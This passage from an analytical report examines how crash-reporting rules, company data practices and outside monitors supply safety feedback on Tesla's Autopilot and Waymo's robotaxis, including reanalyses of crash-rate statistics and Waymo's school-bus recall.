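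Even Tesla does not learn of every crash involving its cars. When NHTSA closed its second Autopilot investigation, it said Tesla mostly receives crash data when an airbag or another explosive restraint fires, and only if the antenna survives and the car has a signal. Airbags deployed in 18 per cent of the crashes that American police recorded in 2021. In August 2025 the agency opened an inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had submitted months after the crashes occurred. Tesla attributed the delay to a problem in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

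The 2025 amendment deliberately exempted some crashes from reporting. Companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash if the only criterion it meets is that a vehicle was towed away, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. Such a crash might involve a car that slides off a wet road into a ditch without setting off its airbags. Loss of grip was common among the crashes in the Autopilot investigation, so the change may hide a type of crash that NHTSA had previously found significant.

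NHTSA acknowledges on its data page that companies have labelled some Level 2 systems as ADS and some ADS as Level 2, and it is working with them to correct the records. The label indicates whether the driver or the system was responsible for watching the road, so an analyst who relies on a wrong label will draw the wrong control structure.

### What outsiders cannot read

A company can claim confidentiality for three fields in a report: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its ODD, and the narrative. NHTSA tells companies to keep these claims narrow and to mark only the sensitive words in the narrative. The agency receives the full text, but the public version omits the parts claimed as confidential, and NHTSA says federal law prevents it from sharing them even with state governments.

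Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the car to supervise. It withheld the narratives from the crash reports that NHTSA published that year, so readers could see the date, the type of object hit and the severity of any injury, but not how the collision happened. Waymo's public reports, filed under the same rules, did include narratives. Outsiders could therefore reconstruct Waymo's crashes in some detail, but Tesla's hardly at all.

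A crash narrative might contain legitimate trade secrets, such as how the software ranks objects. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection but argues that the facts of a crash on a public road should almost never be confidential. This is the better default, since witnesses and the police can describe the same collision without revealing how the software works.

The other two fields matter as much to anyone investigating a crash. At Delray Beach, the main question was whether Autopilot should have been available on that road, and a redacted ODD field would hide the company's answer. Investigators need the software version to judge whether a recall by over-the-air update, such as Tesla's in 2023, worked.

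### The 40 per cent claim

NHTSA's first Autopilot investigation, which followed the Williston crash, shows how poor data can mislead a regulator. When the agency closed the case in January 2017, it reported that Tesla's crash rate had fallen by almost 40 per cent after the company installed Autosteer, from 1.3 to 0.8 airbag deployments per million miles. Tesla had supplied the data, which covered 43,781 cars.

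NHTSA compared miles driven before and after Tesla installed Autosteer, whether or not the driver ever turned it on. The comparison depended on knowing each car's mileage on the day of installation. Quality Control Systems, an American statistical research firm, obtained the data after suing under the Freedom of Information Act and published its reanalysis as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

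The firm found that the mileage at installation was missing for most of the cars. NHTSA had excluded miles it could not assign to the period before or after installation, and most of those miles came from cars with little or no recorded mileage before installation.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 cars each drive 10,000 miles before the installation and 10,000 after it, with ten airbag crashes in each period. The true rate is one crash per million miles in both periods. But if 400 of the cars have no recorded mileage for the first period, the analyst still counts all ten earlier crashes, divides them by 6 million miles instead of 10 million, and gets 1.67 crashes per million miles. The rate then appears to fall by 40 per cent after the installation.

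Quality Control Systems then looked only at the 5,714 cars with complete mileage data. These cars had 32 airbag crashes in about 42 million miles before Autosteer and 64 in about 53 million miles after it. The rate rose 59 per cent, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles.

Tesla objected that the firm had discarded the great majority of the cars. That is a fair objection to any claim that Autosteer causes crashes, because the remaining 13 per cent may not be typical. The numbers are also small, so a standard calculation of the uncertainty puts the true change anywhere between a rise of about 4 per cent and one of about 140 per cent, before allowing for any differences between the two periods. But NHTSA was the one making a claim, and that claim depended on miles that nobody had measured. The reanalysis leaves the 40 per cent figure without support, though it does not show that Autosteer made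 driving more dangerous.

The figure had been in public use for two years when the reanalysis appeared. In March 2018, after the Mountain View crash, Tesla wrote on its blog that the US government had found that Autopilot reduced crash rates by as much as 40 per cent. In control terms, the company's own data had gone to the regulator and come back as an official endorsement. NHTSA told reporters a few weeks later that it had not assessed whether Autosteer was effective, but by then drivers had had more than a year to form beliefs about Autosteer.

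### Tesla's safety reports and the kinds of road people drive on

Tesla also publishes its own crash figures. For the last quarter of 2020, it reported one crash per 3.45 million miles with Autopilot on, and one per 2.05 million miles with Autopilot off but the car's other safety features on. By those figures, drivers using Autopilot crashed about 41 per cent less often per mile.

People mostly use Autopilot on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Suppose a car has 0.2 crashes per million miles on freeways and 0.6 elsewhere, and a driver-assistance system makes no difference to either rate. If drivers do 90 per cent of their assisted miles on freeways but only 30 per cent of their unassisted ones, the assisted rate is 0.24 and the unassisted rate is 0.48, so the system would wrongly appear to halve the crash rate.

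Noah Goodall, a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, measured how differences in freeway driving affect Tesla's crash rate comparisons in *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data* (2023). In his analysis of Tesla's figures, cars using Autopilot had a crash rate 43 per cent lower than cars using only the other safety features. After he adjusted for the amount of freeway driving, the rate was only 10 per cent lower.

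Goodall also adjusted for driver age. Tesla owners include fewer people in the age groups that crash most, and the adjustment raised the reported crash rates by 11 per cent. The adjustment matters for comparing Tesla drivers with the general public, which Goodall could not do directly because Tesla's reports did not state clearly how severe a crash had to be before the company counted it. The two results together therefore do not show that Autopilot makes crashes more likely.

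The adjustments also have weaknesses. Tesla did not publish how its miles divided between types of road, so Goodall had to estimate this from other studies. Conditions also vary within a road type, such as between heavy rain and clear weather on a freeway. A remaining advantage of 10 per cent could be real, or it could come from something he had no data on. Tesla, which held the data, could have answered these questions more reliably than an outside researcher.

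### Mileage

After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended in 2017 that NHTSA set a standard format for data on automated control systems and require manufacturers to report incidents, crashes and the miles driven with the systems on. In February 2021 comments to NHTSA, the board criticised the agency's hands-off approach to the testing of automated vehicles. It cited Tesla as an example because the company was running a test version of its Full Self-Driving software on public roads with little oversight and few reporting requirements.

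NHTSA issued the Standing General Order nearly five months later. The order covers the crash data called for in the 2017 recommendation but not the mileage. In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA again declined to collect mileage. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism that was not designed to support comparisons between companies, and said it could request mileage once it had opened an investigation. It did so in 2024 while checking Tesla's Autopilot recall.

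Crash reports without mileage can be enough to reveal a fault when a single crash is alarming, such as one in which a car drags a pedestrian. They are less useful for finding a fault that appears as a slight rise in ordinary collisions. NHTSA expects 3,704 initial reports of Level 2 crashes a year, which is more than the NTSB's figures imply for the first four and a half years of the order combined. The agencies may be counting differently, or companies may be getting better at detecting crashes. But if the number of reports really has risen that much, NHTSA would want to know whether miles driven with the systems on have risen as much, and the order does not provide that information.

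Nobody is sure how many cars have these systems. The NTSB says that 54 per cent of 2023 models had lane centring, while the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most large carmakers in the United States, says that about a third of that year's vehicles had Level 2 features. Both cite the same industry study.

### The industry's objections

In its comments on the renewal, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that the order burdens companies more than NHTSA acknowledges. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours and that the industry spends 19,208 hours a year on reporting. The Alliance replies that companies must also examine the crashes that turn out not to be reportable. Between 2018 and 2022, manufacturers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year under a separate reporting rule, and the number of cars with Level 2 systems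 is growing.

The Alliance is probably right that the estimate leaves out much of the work. If checking each of those 18,000 claims took an hour, the total would nearly double. But the added hours would equal the work of only about nine full-time employees across the industry. The Alliance does not offer its own estimate. Automatic crash notification, which the NTSB recommends, would reduce the work of checking claims because the car could send the company data showing whether the system had been on.

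The Alliance also considers the figures misleading, noting that they do not account for the number of vehicles or miles driven and arguing that they do not meet the standard needed for statistical comparison or sound policy. The criticism is correct, and the problem especially affects companies that look hardest for crashes, since a company with good telematics will appear worse than one that waits for complaints. But the Alliance proposes removing Level 2 systems from the order, which would leave NHTSA with even less information. Adding mileage and requiring the same crash detection from every company would answer the criticism more directly.

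Another proposal would count only crashes in which the system was on at some point in the five seconds before the crash, in line with a United Nations regulation on driver-assistance systems. NHTSA defends the 30-second window because it allows for the time needed to hand over control and for drivers who are confused about whether the system is on. Its Autopilot investigation supports the longer window, because a five-second limit could have excluded up to 12 of the 55 crashes in the first batch that followed an accidental override of Autosteer.

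The Alliance has a stronger argument about procedure. It says a reporting system that will soon cover most new cars should go through a formal rulemaking, in which the agency publishes a proposal and answers comments. NHTSA now plans to do that. A later administration would also find a regulation harder to withdraw than an order.

### Evidence from the courtroom

Lawsuits can supply feedback that the official channels have missed, because a court can compel a company to produce records and its employees to testify. In the *Benavides* case, Tesla had said it could not find the data that the car recorded in the 2019 crash. An independent specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered data from the car's computer showing that the car had sent the record to Tesla soon after the crash, and Tesla then found its own copy. The *Washington Post* reported this after the verdict in August 2025. Tesla's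 lawyers denied that the company had hidden anything and blamed clumsy handling of the request.

The jury did not have to decide whether the loss of the record was deliberate. Even an innocent mistake matters to the control structure, because the police and the victims' families had to rely on Tesla to tell them what data existed, and Tesla's answer was wrong for several years. NHTSA now asks companies on the Standing General Order form what data is available about a crash, but it has no routine way to check the answer.

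Litigation is also slow and selective. The jury in the *Benavides* case reached its verdict more than six years after the crash, and Tesla had replaced the software many times by then. Lawyers choose cases with serious injuries and a chance of winning, so trials reveal little about minor crashes or patterns across a fleet. Many cases never reach a jury. In April 2024, Tesla settled for a confidential amount with the family of the driver who died at Mountain View, just before their trial was due to start.

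## Waymo robotaxis and school buses: a software recall and what followed

The Standing General Order covers crashes, so companies do not have to report a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Texas, like other American states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a hinged sign on the side of the bus) out, because children may be crossing. In the 2025–26 school year, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, broke this rule at least two dozen times in Austin. Waymo changed its software and filed a recall, but the violations continued.

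NHTSA, the NTSB and Waymo have published documents on these events. The documents do not use STAMP or CAST, so the control loops described below are an interpretation.

### Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street toward the right side of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and down the bus's left side past the stop arm. The car had no safety driver. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar cases had very likely occurred.

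The news from Georgia led the Austin school district to check footage from its bus cameras, which film cars passing an extended stop arm. The district's assistant police chief said that bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars and that his department found the violations only by reviewing the video, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The television station KXAN also reviewed the videos. Some of the cars stopped and then drove around the bus, and children were visible in six of the recordings, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

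### Why the cars drove on

Waymo explained the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December and covering 3,067 cars. Waymo designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A version dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could move off while the bus's lights were still flashing, because its software had calculated that the car was in the way.

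In STAMP terms, holding the car still was a necessary control action, and the software ended it too soon. The feature for priority vehicles had existed before August without causing this behaviour, but it became dangerous when engineers changed another part of the software, which supplied its information. Testing either part alone could have missed the problem.

Waymo's school bus problem resembles the Cruise crash. Both companies had good reason to keep their cars from obstructing other people, and both had software that moved a car when safety required it to stay still. Waymo's repair gave staying still for a bus with its signals on priority over getting out of its way.

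Waymo's engineers found the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in the number of times its cars passed stopped buses. On 30 October, an internal safety committee decided to send out the fix ahead of the normal release schedule, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November.

### Violations after the fix

On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the Austin district that it had updated its software to deal with the problem. The district replied on 20 November with *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). It had counted 19 violations since the school year began, about 1.5 a week, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. A district spokesperson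 told CBS News that Waymo refused (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

The five violations did not prove that the updates weren't working, though the district thought they did. The latest of the 19 violations was on 14 November, according to NewsNation, three days before Waymo finished the rollout, so the cars involved may still have had the old software. But Waymo had sent its reassurance on the first day of the rollout, and the district could not tell which cars had the fix.

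In an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped service during the hours the district wanted, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, about two weeks after every car had received the repair.

The rollout could not explain the next violation. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, the district's police chief said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. That month, Waymo and the district ran a test with seven buses and two Waymo cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations. The NTSB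 is also investigating a pass on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

The fix may have helped. There were five violations in the two months after 14 November. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, there would have been about nine, allowing for about three weeks of school holidays. But even if the rate had not changed, there was about a one-in-nine chance of five or fewer.

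NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026, as it had after Tesla's Autopilot recall. The query covers 2,895 cars, and NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The hazard therefore continued after the repair, but the repair may still have helped, because the period after it was several times longer than the one before. NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential, according to a blog post based on the filing, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

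Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation.

The recall may have covered only one of several causes. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had counted 19 violations by then, so at least seven were not among the 12. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026), and some of these may predate the defect, which Waymo traces to a software version released in August. (Reuters gives six for Atlanta but no time period.) *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in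 Austin* (Korosec, 2025) reports that, according to Waymo, its car in the September incident in Atlanta could not see the bus's lights or stop sign. If so, the software had not detected the signal to stop, which is a different failure from moving off too soon.

### The remote assistant on 12 January

The best-documented violation involved a person. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, released on 3 March 2026, places it at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January on East Oltorf Street in Austin, a road with no median. A westbound bus had stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An unoccupied Waymo car heading east in the left through-lane was the first vehicle to stop.

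Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the eastbound right lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers.

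It is fairly clear that the software in Austin stopped the car and kept it still while it waited for an answer from a human, who then gave the wrong one. Koopman recommended this kind of wait after the Cruise crash.

Engineers define remote assistance as information or advice, and the ADS formally remains the driver. In a control diagram, however, the agent is a controller, because the agent's answer let the car proceed. In Thomas's form, the unsafe control action is "the remote assistant provides the answer 'No' when a stopped school bus has its signals on." The agent also had a separate process model of the street, built from what the car and the interface sent to the agent in Michigan. The software's process model was uncertain about the signals, and the software resolved that uncertainty with an incorrect value from the agent's model.

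The NTSB has not yet published what the agent could see. An investigator using CAST would want to know whether the screen showed live video or still images, since a strobing light can be dark in a single frame. Four other cars had passed the bus by then, which could have suggested to anyone watching that the bus was not signalling. The wording of the prompt may also have contributed, because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and the agent's "No" could have applied to either part. The agent's workload, training in Texas law and time allowed to answer would also matter.

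The NTSB had not determined a cause when a trade magazine ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) in March, and its investigation was still open in November. The remote agent's answer was wrong, but designers can expect such errors. The software could have kept the car still for as long as its own sensors detected a stop arm, whatever the agent replied. It could also have required the agent to confirm that the arms had folded back in. Waiting too long behind a bus causes only a short delay, so the agent's "No" should need stronger support than a "Yes". However, a rule that nobody could override might leave a car waiting indefinitely beside a parked bus with a broken stop arm.

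NHTSA had considered this possibility before the event. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, it asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed. It also requested video of any remote assistance in past incidents and an explanation of how Waymo changes the interface its agents use. Waymo filed its recall report a week later, without mentioning remote assistance. The repair ranked staying still above clearing the way, but this could not help once the car had the wrong answer about the signals.

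Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully addressed the issue, and he expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### The district's cameras

California's regulators depended on Cruise for the recording of its crash. The Austin school district had its own video of every violation it counted, so it could send its findings to Waymo and speak to reporters without asking the company for anything. NHTSA's email of 24 November came four days after the district's letter and cites the district's count of 19 violations.

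Waymo's own monitoring had detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus on 22 September and then drove on, and its engineers found the software fault themselves. The district's main contribution was an outside count that continued after Waymo had declared the fix complete. Without that count, the public evidence in December would have been mostly Waymo's statement that performance had "meaningfully improved" (quoted in Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*).

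The feedback was better than in San Francisco, but the district had little control. It could ask Waymo to suspend service at certain hours, and Waymo could refuse. It could also issue tickets, which Bot Mutiny puts at $300 each, citing Reuters, so tickets for all 24 violations would have come to $7,200. The feedback was also late. The cameras had recorded violations for weeks before anyone checked the footage for Waymo cars, and the district checked only because of a video from another state. A city without cameras on its buses would have had no footage to check.

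### Santa Monica

Eleven days after the event on East Oltorf Street, a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the facts so far. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, the car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned onto 24th Street with nobody inside. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last one, went around its front and ran across the road, emerging from behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car was traveling at 17 mph and braked, but its front right corner hit her. She fell, got up and walked to the curb with minor injuries.

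The car stopped almost at once and stayed in its lane. A remote agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it waited for the police. Cruise's car, by contrast, had moved off by itself. Waymo told NHTSA about the crash the day it happened. On 28 January, Waymo filed its report under the Standing General Order and NHTSA opened an investigation.

Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, and its model estimates that a human driver would have hit her at 14 mph, according to Education Week. The comparison gives the human the same starting speed, so it measures how quickly the car reacted, not whether it should have been going slower. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA noted other children nearby, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. The agency is investigating whether the car used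 appropriate caution.

The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Nothing published shows that the car broke the lower limit, since it could have gently gained 2 mph in that distance. For a given braking force and distance, the square of a car's speed falls by a fixed amount. By Waymo's figures, the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so that amount was 17² − 6², or 253, which is enough to stop a car from just under 16 mph. If those figures are right, the same braking from the same point would have stopped the car before it reached her had it been going 15 mph. The NTSB has not yet published a speed at impact.

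### Waymo's safety record and school buses

Waymo defends its cars mainly by comparing them with human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when the company announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* lists the company's claims of 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, 91 per cent fewer with serious injuries, and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes, the last of which is about the same as Peña's twelvefold difference. All these figures come from Waymo and depend on how it matched its cars with human drivers on similar roads.

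Even if all these figures are right, they are almost no evidence of how safely the cars behave around school buses. An injury-crash rate counts only crashes that injure someone, and none of the violations did, so the fleet could have gone on passing buses for months without changing the rate. There were also too few passes for the lack of collisions to be reassuring. If each pass had a one-in-ten chance of hitting a child, there would still be an 8 per cent chance of 24 passes without a collision. The real risk is surely much lower, because the cars detect pedestrians and can brake for them.

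Waymo points out in its recall report that the sensors that detect people kept working while its cars drove past stopped school buses. This is a reasonable defense when a child is in plain view, but a bus can hide a child until she steps out. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car could not stop in time for a girl who ran out from behind a parked vehicle. The law requires drivers to wait whether or not they can see a child.

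Peña also said that Waymo's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, who he noted had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin before the district reduced the number. He may be right, as human drivers clearly do badly. Five of them passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the totals do not settle the question. Peña said Waymo's cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week across the country. If the figure were 2,000 a week, they would have had about 40,000 encounters between late August and mid-January, and Austin's 24 violations would amount to one in about 1,700. The true rate is probably higher, because the encounters come from every city Waymo serves and the violations from one district.

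Thousands of cars running the same software will repeat a mistake whenever the same conditions arise, whereas one person who ignores a stop arm does not make the next driver more likely to do so. The shared software also makes the mistake easier to correct, since one update reaches every car.

In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Comparing violations per encounter before and after 17 November would be a far better test of whether the repair worked than counting citations. Outsiders cannot make that comparison while the total number of incidents is confidential.
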